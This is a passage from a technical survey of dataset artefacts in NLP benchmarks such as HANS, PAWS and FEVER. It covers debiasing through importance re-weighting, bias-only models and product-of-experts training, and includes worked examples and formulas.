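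With the largest set, accuracy on HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap pairs rose from 28% to 73%, and accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. BERT's accuracy on subject-object swaps reached 53% with 101 added pairs and 100% with 405. Accuracy also rose on constructions that the added pairs did not contain. It went from 41% to 89% on non-entailments with prepositional phrases, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" paired with "The doctors saw the manager". Pairs of scrambled sentences with random labels had no such effect, so showing BERT that overlap can be uninformative was not enough.

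These gains support the idea of a missing connection, but the results on passives fit the other hypothesis better. BERT reached only 13% on non-entailed passives with the largest set of swaps, and 1% when Min and colleagues added passive sentences instead. The swaps also made BERT less accurate on high-overlap pairs where entailment does hold.

MNLI contains 261 counterexamples with complete word overlap, not many fewer than the 405 pairs Min and colleagues used to teach BERT about swaps. But about half of MNLI's counterexamples involve a negation, while all of Min and colleagues' pairs depend on who did what to whom. The content of the counterexamples therefore seems to matter at least as much as their number, and re-weighting cannot change that content.

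### PAWS

Zhang and colleagues created PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) to supply non-duplicate pairs with high word overlap, which are rare in the Quora data. A program takes real sentences from Quora and Wikipedia, tags each word by type, such as adjective or place name, and looks for ways to swap words of the same type. For example, it can turn "Flights from New York to Florida" into "Flights from Florida to New York". The program discards a new sentence if a language model gives it a much lower probability than the original. Only about 3% of the source sentences yielded a usable swap.

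People then corrected or rejected awkward sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues kept pairs on which at least four raters agreed. The full collection has 108,463 pairs, 12,665 of them from Quora.

Six models trained on the ordinary Quora data all scored above 83% on the ordinary test and below 40% on the Quora part of PAWS. BERT fell from 90.5% to 33.5%. Only 31.3% of the PAWS pairs from Quora are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31%. That is a better comparison than random guessing, and it suggests that BERT behaved much like such a model.

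When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to 85.0% on PAWS and stayed at 90.5% on the ordinary test. The accuracy on PAWS of a model that compares only the words and adjacent word pairs in each sentence rose by one point, to 30.0%. As with DA on HANS, training examples help only if the model can represent the difference they illustrate.

### The symmetric FEVER test

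Word overlap is not the main problem in fact verification, where the wording of a claim can give away its label without any evidence. Schuster and colleagues designed a test in which this cannot work. They took a claim and its evidence from FEVER, and wrote a second claim and second evidence that have the same relation to each other but state a contrary fact. Then they crossed the two pairs:

| | Evidence: Tim Roth is an English actor | Evidence: Tim Roth is an American actor |
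|---|---|---|
| **Claim: Tim Roth is English** | supports | refutes |
| **Claim: Tim Roth is American** | refutes | supports |

Each claim occurs once with each label, and so does each piece of evidence. Any word or phrase in a claim is therefore equally common with both labels, and a model that reads only the claim cannot exceed 50% accuracy. The test has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals. Two people checked 285 of the pairs and agreed with the labels in 94% of cases.

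NSMN, then the best system for classifying FEVER claims, scored 81.8% on the original "supports" and "refutes" pairs and 58.7% on the new ones. BERT fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Schuster and colleagues chose the 239 original pairs from those that NSMN classified correctly, which may have favoured claims with phrases that hint at the label and so exaggerated NSMN's drop. But BERT's accuracy dropped even further, and they didn't use BERT to select the pairs.

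Both the wording of the claims and the models' knowledge of the world may contribute to the low scores. Tim Roth is English, and a model that learned this from Wikipedia may reject the claim that he is American even when the evidence it is given supports it. Schuster and colleagues count this as a failure too, because a fact-checking system should follow the evidence it retrieves, which may have changed since training. The test does not separate the two causes, and re-weighting the phrases in claims addresses only the wording.

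### The same training with different results

A single HANS score can be misleading. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run used the same pre-trained BERT and the same data, and the runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random initial weights of the classifier on top of BERT.

On MNLI the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap pairs they scored between 5% and 55%, with an average of 28%. On subject-object swaps they scored between 0% and 66%, with an average of 19%, so the 0% in the original HANS paper was at the bottom of the range. Other failures were more consistent; for example, no model got more than 4% of the non-entailed passives right.

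McCoy, Min and Linzen suspect that the training loss has many minima that are about equally good, and that which one a run reaches depends on chance. The 100 models do seem to fall into distinct groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found that the models that did well on the overlap pairs and those that did badly lie in separate basins of the loss. A basin is a region of parameter settings with low loss, separated from other basins by settings with higher loss.

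The standard deviation on the overlap pairs was 12 points, so in studies of re-weighting, a difference of ten or twenty points between one run with weights and one without could easily be chance. Averaging a few runs still leaves a lot of uncertainty. When Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT three times, they got an average of 9.5% on these pairs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

### Why more pre-training helps

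Later encoders, which like BERT turn text into numbers for a classifier, do much better on HANS. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but learned from about ten times as much text. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over five runs, and the PAWS column covers the Quora part of that dataset.

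| Model | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pre-training seems to help a model learn more from the few counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut in its fine-tuning data, and to do little when there are none. Tu and colleagues removed MNLI's non-entailments in order of word overlap, highest first. Accuracy on HANS fell for every model, and with 6.4% removed, most of the pre-trained models were close to chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random did no harm.

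Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailments with complete word overlap in MNLI. McCoy and colleagues found only 261, presumably because the two teams matched words differently. About 85% of the 727 resemble HANS's lexical overlap pairs. RoBERTa's advantage over BERT was about 13 points in that group and 11 in the other two.

The counterexamples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The common practice of stopping training when the ordinary score stops improving therefore ends training too early for the counterexamples. This complicates comparisons with re-weighting, because longer training without weights might produce some of the gain that re-weighting gives in a short run.

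PAWS remained hard for all of these models. Quora has 247 non-duplicate pairs with identical words, and Tu and colleagues suspect that this is too few for such varied sentences. They also trained models directly on up to about 12,000 examples each from HANS and PAWS. The models quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS, where sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS. So the number of counterexamples a model needs depends on how complicated the pattern is.

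Tu and colleagues raised BERT's PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9% by training it on MNLI and other sentence-pair data alongside Quora. When they removed 228 counterexamples from Quora, the score fell to 38.2%. Removing the counterexamples from MNLI made little difference, so the extra data mainly helped the model learn from the counterexamples in Quora.

### Objections to the tests

The sentences in HANS are stilted, and some are hard for people. Many readers have to reread "The senators paid in the office danced" from the beginning. McCoy and colleagues had 95 crowd workers label a sample, and the workers averaged 76% accuracy, compared with 92% for similar workers on MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97%. Difficulty alone does not explain the models' errors, because the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), whereas the models failed almost entirely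 on non-entailments.

The problem also occurs in natural sentences. PAWS starts from real text, and all 100 BERT models got some of the same MNLI pairs wrong. In one of these pairs, a man leaves his horse Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses. The more serious limitation of HANS is that its thirty templates cover only a small part of English grammar, and a model can master them without becoming reliable on longer sentences.

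Challenge sets can also contain artefacts of their own. In PAWS, swapping words usually produces non-paraphrases (88% of the time on Wikipedia). Zhang and colleagues therefore added paraphrases by translating sentences into German and back, which worked 95% of the time. A model could then have learned to recognise the translations. To prevent this, they paired swapped sentences with translated ones, so that translated sentences occur with both labels. This seems to have worked at the level of single words, since their simplest model, trained on the Wikipedia part, scored 55.8%, about what it would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". They also left some pairs of identical sentences in the training data, because a model trained without them would rate a sentence as unlike itself.

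Such artefacts matter most when someone trains a model on the challenge data, as the passives in the HANS experiment illustrate. A model that has never seen the challenge set cannot have learned patterns that exist only there, but it can still benefit from an uneven mix of labels. On the Quora part of PAWS, a model that ignored word order and always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%, roughly twice BERT's score.

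HANS has equal numbers of both labels, but its overall accuracy can hide how differently a model treats them. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava published scores for new training runs that show the two labels separately:

| | Overall | Non-entailed lexical overlap | Non-entailed subsequence | Non-entailed constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 52.4% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
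| RoBERTa-base | 74.5% | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% |

RoBERTa's moderate overall score combines nearly perfect accuracy on the entailments with about 50% on the non-entailments. It correctly classifies most sentences with rearranged words, but still usually labels a hypothesis as entailed when it is an unbroken piece of the premise. This fits the counts from MNLI, where the overlap rule was most reliable for such copied fragments.

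## How the weights are calculated

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the dataset, while re-weighting lowers a weighted average, Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on pair *i* and wᵢ is that pair's weight. Most ways of choosing the weights come from importance weighting, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes as a procedure borrowed from computational statistics. The weight is how common a kind of example should be, divided by how common it is in the data.

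For a known shortcut feature V, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, write this ratio as

w(y, v) = P(Y = y) · P(V = v) / P(Y = y, V = v).

Each weight is the share of the data that a combination of label and feature would make up if the two were independent, divided by the share it actually makes up. In the toy dataset of 1,000 pairs, half the pairs are entailments and half have high overlap, so each of the four combinations would make up 25% under independence. High-overlap entailments actually make up 45% and get a weight of 0.56, while high-overlap non-entailments make up 5% and get a weight of 5. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which model has the lowest loss, so only the ratio between weights matters. Here, a counterexample should weigh nine times as much as an easy pair, meaning one on which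 the overlap rule is right. Three methods designed for language data all give this ratio on the toy dataset, but they give different weights on less tidy data.

### Weights from a model of the selection

Zhang and colleagues, who tested how well the leakage features predict the labels in the Quora data, start from a story about how the builders chose the pairs. Imagine a large pool of pairs in which a feature *l* carries no information about the label. Each time the builders draw a pair from the pool, they have a "sampling intention" S, which is the label they want at that moment. They keep the pair if its label Y matches S and discard it otherwise. The story rests on two assumptions:

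- Neutrality: P(Y | L) = P(Y). In the pool, the feature does not predict the label.
- Selection through the feature alone: P(S | X, Y, L) = P(S | L). Once the feature is known, the builders' intention depends on nothing else about the pair, neither its meaning X nor its label.

A pair with label *y* and feature *l* then enters the dataset with probability P(S = y | l), and its weight is the inverse of that probability:

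w = 1 / P(S = y | l).

A pair that had one chance in ten of being kept therefore stands for ten pairs in the pool.

The proof that this removes the bias is short. Because selection works through the feature alone, the kept pairs have the distribution

P(x, y, l | kept) = P(x, y, l) · P(S = y | l) / P(S = Y),

where P(S = Y) is the share of the pool that the builders keep. Multiplying each pair's loss by the weight cancels P(S = y | l). What remains is the average loss over the whole pool, divided by the constant P(S = Y). The weighted loss is thus proportional to the loss on the neutral pool for any model and any loss function, and training on one aims at the same target as training on the other.

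The proof does not use the neutrality assumption. That assumption is needed to find the probabilities, because nobody recorded the builders' intentions. Let *q* be the share of pairs with feature *l* in the finished dataset that have label 1. Under both assumptions,

P(S = 1 | l) = q · P(Y = 0) / ( q · P(Y = 0) + (1 − q) · P(Y = 1) ).

If the two labels are equally common in the pool, this reduces to P(S = 1 | l) = q. Anyone can then infer the intentions from the labels.

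In the toy dataset, 90% of the high-overlap pairs are entailments, so the builders wanted an entailment 90% of the time when overlap was high. High-overlap entailments therefore get a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, and high-overlap non-entailments get 1/0.1 = 10. The weights are swapped for low-overlap pairs, with 10 for entailments and 1.11 for non-entailments.

| | Entailment | Non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
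| High overlap | 450 × 1.11 = 500 | 50 × 10 = 500 |
| Low overlap | 50 × 10 = 500 | 450 × 1.11 = 500 |

Every cell now has a total weight of 500, and the overlap rule is right on exactly half of the overall weight. In Zhang and colleagues' account, the builders also discard one easy pair in ten, which implies a pool of 2,000 pairs. If the builders kept every easy pair, a pool of 1,800 could have produced the same table. The ratio of the weights is nine to one in both cases.

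Real features rarely take only two values, so a classifier has to estimate the share *q*. For the Quora data, Zhang and colleagues trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the three leakage features. They split the data into 100 parts and predicted the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the other 99, so that a pair's own label would not influence its weight.

The method extends to three labels. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) applies it to hypotheses that reveal the label in SNLI and MNLI. If the labels are equally common, the weight is 1/P(y | h), the inverse of the probability of the correct label y given only the hypothesis h.

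### Weights that even out the phrases

A claim in a fact-verification dataset can contain several give-away phrases at once, some pointing to different labels. Schuster and colleagues therefore look for a single set of weights that evens out all of the phrases together. Each claim *i* gets a weight of 1 + αᵢ, where αᵢ is zero or more. For a phrase *j* and a label *c*, the bias is the label's share of the weight among claims that contain the phrase:

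bⱼᶜ = (total weight of claims with phrase *j* and label *c*) / (total weight of claims with phrase *j*).

With three labels, the largest of a phrase's three shares is at best one third. The method chooses the αᵢ to minimise

Σⱼ max_c bⱼᶜ + λ ‖α‖₂.

The sum adds the largest share for each phrase. The last term is a penalty that grows with the size of the added weights, and λ sets its strength. Schuster and colleagues solve this once, before training, so the same weights work with any model.

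The method can be applied to the toy dataset by using "high overlap" and "low overlap" in place of two phrases. Only the counterexamples need extra weight. At high overlap, the entailments' share is 450 / (450 + 50(1 + α)), which reaches one half at α = 8. Each entailment then has a weight of 1 and each counterexample a weight of 9, the same ratio as before. But the penalty can keep the method from reaching full balance. If λ is below about 0.0056, full balance gives the lowest total. At λ = 0.01, the best α is about 3.4, and entailments keep 67% of the weight at high overlap. Above 0.018, the best α is zero, so no examples are re-weighted.

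On FEVER's training set, the weights nearly balanced the labels for the most prominent phrases. The share of claims labelled "refutes" fell from 83% to 35% among those containing "did not", and from 90% to 33% among those containing "yet to". For all ten of the top phrases for "refutes", the weighted share was between 30% and 35%. These figures don't show whether the thousands of rarer words are also balanced.

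Unlike Zhang and colleagues' weights, these have no proof that they reproduce any particular neutral distribution. The objective also counts every phrase equally, however rare. A phrase that occurs only in refuted claims has a share of 100% under any weights, so it adds a constant to the sum and the method cannot correct its bias.

### Weights from a bias-only model's mistakes

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, use a simpler formula as a baseline for their own methods. They first train a bias-only model, a deliberately limited model that predicts the label from the artefact alone. Each pair's weight is then one minus the probability this model gives to the correct label:

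w = 1 − b(y).

The formula is still a standard baseline, and *DBR* (2025) lists it as "Example Reweight". On the toy dataset, a bias-only model whose only input is overlap gives the correct label a probability of 90% on easy pairs and 10% on counterexamples, so easy pairs get a weight of 0.1 and counterexamples get 0.9. At high overlap, the total weight is 450 × 0.1 = 45 for the entailments and 50 × 0.9 = 45 for the non-entailments.

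With two labels, the weights always balance the labels within each feature value if the bias-only model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the share of pairs with each label for that value. Suppose *n* pairs have some feature value and a share *p* of them have one label. Those *np* pairs each get a weight of 1 − *p*, and the other *n*(1 − *p*) pairs each get a weight of *p*. Both groups therefore have a total weight of *np*(1 − *p*).

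Clark and colleagues' weights, however, change the relative frequencies of the feature values. With inverse-probability weights, *n* pairs with the same feature value always total 2*n*. With Clark and colleagues' weights, they total 2*np*(1 − *p*), which shrinks as the feature becomes more predictive. If the toy dataset had another 1,000 pairs with medium overlap, half of them entailments, each would weigh 0.5 and together they would total 500, compared with 180 for the original 1,000. The medium-overlap pairs would be half of the data but have 74% of the weight. The model would then learn mostly from pairs on which overlap is uninformative, which may be sensible but isn't the same as training on the neutral pool.

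With three labels, even the balance within a feature value can fail. Suppose the bias-only model correctly gives the labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1:

| Share of pairs | Weight, 1 − *b* | Share × weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 26% |

The favoured label's share falls from 80% to 47%, which is still well above one third, so a model that uses only the feature would still do best by predicting that label. Inverse-probability weights of 1.25, 10 and 10 would give each label a share of exactly one third.

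Clark and colleagues found a more extreme case in a synthetic version of MNLI. They added a token to each hypothesis that named the correct label only 3% of the time, so it nearly always ruled one label out. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every pair, which made the weights nearly uniform. They conclude that re-weighting in general is weak when there aren't at least a few examples free of the bias. The problem may be narrower and lie in the weighting formula. Weighting each pair by one minus the probability of its correct label gives the 3% of pairs whose token names the correct label only about 5% of the total weight. Weighting by the inverse of that probability would give them a third, but each of those pairs would have a weight of around 33.

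In any formula, the weight has to depend on the label as well as the feature. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) defines the weight as 1 / (confidence^λ + ε), where "confidence" is the confidence of a model that reads only the hypothesis. If this means the model's highest probability, whichever label receives it, then easy pairs and counterexamples with the same feature get the same weight. In the toy dataset, every pair would have a confidence of 90%, so re-weighting would change nothing.

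### What the weights cost

After re-weighting, half of the toy dataset's total weight rests on 100 counterexamples. A few odd pairs among them can now affect the model much more than before. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

When all the weights are equal, n_eff equals the number of pairs. In the toy dataset, the weights add up to 2,000 and their squares to about 11,111, so n_eff is 2,000² / 11,111 = 360. A weighted average over the 1,000 pairs is therefore roughly as noisy as a plain average over 360 pairs from the neutral pool. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 also give 360 because their ratio is the same.

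The effective sample size falls quickly as the artefact gets stronger. If a share *p* of the pairs at each overlap level has the favoured label, the effective size of *n* pairs is 4*np*(1 − *p*). For example, 1,000 pairs count as 360 when *p* is 90%, but as only about 40 when *p* is 99%.

These figures are only rules of thumb. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting survey data, notes that the standard formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the quantity being averaged. That assumption is false here, because a model that relies on overlap has a loss of 2.30 on each counterexample and 0.11 on each easy pair, so the pairs with larger weights also have larger losses. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) criticises the formula more broadly for ignoring what is being averaged, since the same weights can work well for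 one average and very badly for another.

The weights also magnify errors in the estimated probabilities. Suppose an overconfident bias-only model gives high-overlap pairs a 95% probability of entailment when the true share is 90%. Its estimate for non-entailment is then 5% instead of 10%, which doubles the weight of each non-entailment from 10 to 20. Non-entailments then have 68% of the total weight among high-overlap pairs. The artefact is now reversed, and a model could do better by treating high overlap as a sign of non-entailment. Clark and colleagues' formula gives no large weights, but the ratio of its non-entailment weight to its entailment weight changes in the same way, from 0.9 against 0.1 to 0.95 against 0.05.

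Zhang and colleagues' weights for the Quora data ranged from 0.51 to 4,953.17 after they scaled the average to 1. One pair out of about 400,000 had more than 1% of the total weight. Its estimated probability must have been around one in 10,000. A random forest can hardly distinguish that from one in 5,000, an estimate that would have halved the pair's weight.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, measured how well calibrated bias-only models are. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed shares was 9.8 percentage points for a model using word-overlap features on MNLI, 7.1 for a claim-only model on FEVER and 3.0 for a hypothesis-only model on MNLI. The overlap model was overconfident, as in the example above, and the hypothesis-only model was underconfident. Xiong and colleagues also proved that, with two equally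 common labels, increasing this gap beyond a certain threshold makes the main model agree less often with the rule it should learn. They therefore fit a small correction to the bias-only model's probabilities before calculating the weights. The better of the two corrections they tested reduced the gaps to 4.5, 1.7 and 0.9 points.

Another remedy is to flatten the weights. In their follow-up on hypotheses, Zhang and colleagues replace the inverse probability with

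w = 1 / ( (1 − ε) · P(y | h) + ε ),

which can never exceed 1/ε. They checked the effect by training a model on the hypotheses alone with these weights and measuring its AUC, a score that is 0.5 if predictions are no better than chance. On SNLI the score was 0.85 without weights and 0.48 with unsmoothed weights, slightly below chance, which they put down to errors in the estimated probabilities. It was 0.53 at ε = 0.01 and 0.77 at ε = 0.1. So a little smoothing cost almost nothing, while a larger amount brought most of the artefact back.

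Kimura and Hino describe a different way to flatten the weights, raising them to a power between 0 and 1. The toy dataset shows what each choice gives up:

| Weights | Easy pair | Counterexample | Entailments' share at high overlap | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Square root of inverse probability | 1.05 | 3.16 | 75% | 800 |
| Schuster and colleagues, λ = 0.01 | 1 | 4.42 | 67% | 631 |
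| Inverse probability, ε = 0.1 | 1.10 | 5.26 | 65% | 595 |
| Inverse probability | 1.11 | 10 | 50% | 360 |
| One minus probability | 0.1 | 0.9 | 50% | 360 |

### Sampling in proportion to weight

Each training step usually calculates the gradient (the direction in which to change the parameters) from a small random batch rather than the whole dataset. In the toy dataset, a batch of 32 pairs contains about three counterexamples on average, and about one batch in thirty contains none. When a batch contains counterexamples, their weights make the step much larger.

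One can instead sample each pair with a probability proportional to its weight and leave the loss unchanged. About half of every batch then consists of counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues did this in both of their studies to keep training stable, because their weights varied so much.

An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, show why resampling and reweighting behave differently although their average step is the same. In one illustration, a parameter θ has a good solution at 1 and a worse one at −1. The examples that pull θ towards 1 should make up 60% of the data but make up only 10%, so each gets a weight of 6. With a learning rate of 0.5, each such example moves θ by three times its distance from 1. Five of these in a row take θ from 1.1 to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and then −2.2, where the other examples pull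 it to the worse solution. Resampling draws the same examples more often but keeps their weight at 1, so each one halves θ's distance from 1. A lower learning rate would also have prevented the overshoot, but the largest weight determines how low the rate has to be, and in the Quora data the largest weight was nearly 5,000.

Sampling adds no information. In 1,000 draws from the toy dataset, each counterexample comes up about five times and each easy pair about 0.56 times, so the model trains on the same 100 counterexamples repeatedly. The effective sample size does not reflect this repetition. Elvira and colleagues point out that the formula returns to its maximum after resampling because all the weights are equal again, even if every draw was a copy of the same item. Neither procedure guarantees that a large model will end up different, because the effect of weights can fade as training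 continues.

### Weighted tests

The same weights can also correct scores on a test set that has the same artefact as the training set. The weighted score is the total weight of the pairs the model gets right, divided by the total weight of all pairs. On a test set with the toy dataset's proportions, the overlap rule gets 90% of pairs right but has a weighted score of 50%. Zhang and colleagues propose using the weighted score to estimate a model's accuracy on the neutral pool without collecting new data. They also weight the validation set, which guides choices such as when to stop training.

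The weights were tested on a classifier that sees only the three leakage features. Applying them lowered its accuracy on the Quora test set from 79.6% to 54.4%, compared with 51.6% for always giving the same answer. The weights therefore removed most, but not all, of the classifier's advantage over this baseline. The paper attributes the remainder to imperfect probability estimates.

A weighted test is noisier than its size suggests, for the same reason as weighted training, and it depends on the same assumptions. If the dataset builders' choices depended on something that the weights leave out, the error affects both training and testing, so a good score does not rule it out. An independently built challenge set is a better check.

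### Whether the assumptions hold

All three methods require somebody to name the artefact first, or at least to say which part of the input contains it. Weights calculated from word overlap balance only overlap, and they leave other patterns unchanged or even strengthen them. For example, balancing the MNLI pairs with complete word overlap makes each counterexample weigh about 8.3 times as much as an entailment, but about half of the counterexamples have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks. If none of the entailments has such a negation, the rule "answer entailment unless the premise has an extra negation" is right on about 75% of the weight after balancing. Training then no longer rewards using overlap alone, but it does reward combining overlap with the negation shortcut.

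The same counterexamples cast doubt on the assumption that selection depends only on the feature. If that assumption holds, the counterexamples in the dataset are representative of those left out, so giving them extra weight can make up for the missing ones. But if crowd workers produced high-overlap counterexamples mostly by adding a negation, the weights only make those pairs count for more and don't make up for the missing pairs about who paid whom.

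Well-behaved weights do not show that the selection model is right. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) reports an example from a different field, where the true rate was known. The task was to estimate how often a language model's written reasoning passes a faithfulness test, using only problems that the model had answered correctly. The estimate used inverse-probability weights based on the number of reasoning steps. The weights looked harmless, with a maximum of 3.83 and an effective sample size of 472, but the weighted estimate was 56.4%, while the true rate over all problems was 50.7%. The weights removed only 23% of the original error, and a finer estimate of the probabilities removed 34%.

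The dataset must also contain counterexamples. In *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) state this as a condition of the general method: every kind of example that occurs in the target distribution must have some chance of selection. If the toy dataset had no high-overlap non-entailments, no weight could bring that cell up to 500. Makar and colleagues require the same, and warn that weighting alone has a high variance even when the condition holds. In a finite dataset, having very few counterexamples can be almost as bad as having none.

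Cortes and colleagues' setting is easier in another way, because they have a large collection of unlabelled examples from the target distribution. If selection does not depend on the label, they can estimate each selected example's chance of selection by comparing the selected examples with that collection. Sentence-pair datasets have no such collection, and their selection does depend on the label, so Zhang and colleagues rely on the neutrality assumption instead.

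Neutrality is a more plausible assumption for the Quora counts than for word overlap, which is probably related to the label in ordinary text too. Someone who believed that 60% of high-overlap pairs and 40% of low-overlap pairs are entailments in ordinary text could aim for those shares instead. The toy weights would then be 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and 0.4/0.1 = 4, and the effective sample size would be 500 rather than 360. But the 60% figure would have to come from outside the dataset.

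Newer work often sets the same target without addressing this question. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) requires P(Y | B) = P(Y) for every biased feature B in the data used to teach large models to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues were more cautious, writing that they could not say how far their own assumptions hold for the Quora data or how the neutral pool relates to real questions. In the follow-up, they left open whether the patterns in NLI hypotheses should be absent or are partly natural.

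## Experiments in which the bias is named in advance

The weights described so far require someone to identify the misleading feature. Several teams have trained models with such weights, and others have used knowledge of the feature to change the loss in a different way. In every experiment but one, where a program did it, a person picked out the feature beforehand.

### Weights for question pairs and claims

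Zhang and colleagues, who calculated weights to counter the leakage features in the Quora data, first checked whether an ordinary network learns the bias. It might not, since its input contains only the words of the questions and not how often they occur. They trained a Siamese LSTM, which encodes both questions with the same recurrent network and compares the results. They then tested it on 517,970 pairs, each made of a training question and an exact copy of it. All of these pairs are duplicates, but the network gave lower scores to questions that occur only once in the dataset. It had apparently learned something about which questions are rare, perhaps by memorising them.

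They then trained the network ten times with weights and ten times without. The average accuracies were:

| Test | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | 83.97% | 82.90% |
| Quora, weighted score | 78.76% | 80.11% |
| Questions paired with themselves | 89.46% | 92.62% |
| MSRP | 51.94% | 56.77% |
| SICK (similarity) | 64.95% | 66.05% |

The rise in the weighted score is weak evidence, because the test uses the same kind of weights as the training. MSRP and SICK are better tests because other people built them using other methods. But on MSRP, the weighted network still did worse than always answering "paraphrase", which scores 66.5% on the test split.

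A network that answered "duplicate" more often would also score higher on MSRP and on questions paired with themselves. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent a shift towards that answer by keeping the duplicates' share of the total weight unchanged. SICK is less sensitive to this problem because its two labels are about equally common, and the gain there was only 1.1 points.

The results on fact verification were similarly modest. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on FEVER, weighting the examples so that give-away phrases were spread more evenly across the labels. Its accuracy on the symmetric pairs they had written rose from 58.3% to 61.6%, while its accuracy on FEVER's development set fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. ESIM, the older network, gained 3.4 points on the symmetric pairs and lost 4.8 on the development set. The symmetric test set has 956 pairs, so BERT's gain is about 32 pairs at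 most.

Although the weights had nearly balanced the labels for the most prominent phrases, BERT's score stayed much closer to 50%, the score of a model that reads only the claim, than to its score on ordinary data. Balancing the labels was evidently not enough to make BERT rely on the evidence. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, did better on the same test using a product of experts. Their BERT rose from 56.5% to 66.3%, and its development score did not fall.

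### Multiplying two models' predictions

In a product of experts, a bias-only model and a main model answer each training example together. If the bias-only model gives label *k* a probability of b(k) and the main model gives it p(k), their combined probability is

p̂(k) = p(k) · b(k) / Σⱼ p(j) · b(j).

The loss depends on p̂, but training updates only the main model, which is then used alone at test time. This is meant to make the main model learn what the bias-only model could not capture.

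Clark and colleagues justify the multiplication with Bayes' rule. If the biased features and the rest of the example are independent given the label, the probability of a label given the whole example is proportional to its probability given the biased features times its probability given the rest, divided by the label's overall frequency. The labels in MNLI are about equally common, so the division can be ignored. The main model should then learn to predict the label from the rest of the example.

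At the start of training, the product behaves much like re-weighting. The main model turns a score z(k) for each label into a probability, and the gradient of the combined loss with respect to the correct label's score is

∂ℓ / ∂z(y) = −(1 − p̂(y)).

While the main model still gives every label the same probability, p cancels from the formula for p̂, so p̂ = b and the gradient has size 1 − b(y). Clark and colleagues use this same quantity as the weight in their re-weighting baseline. Under re-weighting, the gradient for such a model with K labels has size (1 − b(y)) · (1 − 1/K), which differs only by a constant factor.

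The two methods start to differ as soon as the main model learns something. In the toy dataset, the bias-only model assigns the correct label a probability of 90% on easy pairs and 10% on counterexamples. The table shows the size of the gradient on the correct label's score at the start, and later, when the main model assigns the correct label a probability of 90% on every pair.

| Main model | Method | Easy pair | Counterexample | Ratio |
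|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Re-weighting | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| Uniform | Product | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 90% correct | Re-weighting | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 90% correct | Product | 0.012 | 0.50 | 41 |

If the main model gives the correct label of a counterexample a probability of 90%, this only cancels out the bias-only model's equally confident wrong answer, so the combined probability of the correct label is still 50%. Training with the product therefore keeps updating the main model on counterexamples long after re-weighting has nearly stopped doing so.

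The product also handles three labels better than re-weighting does. Weighting each example by one minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label can still leave the favoured label with the most total weight. With the product, if the bias-only model's probabilities are right, a main model that used only the same feature could do no better than predict a uniform distribution over the labels.

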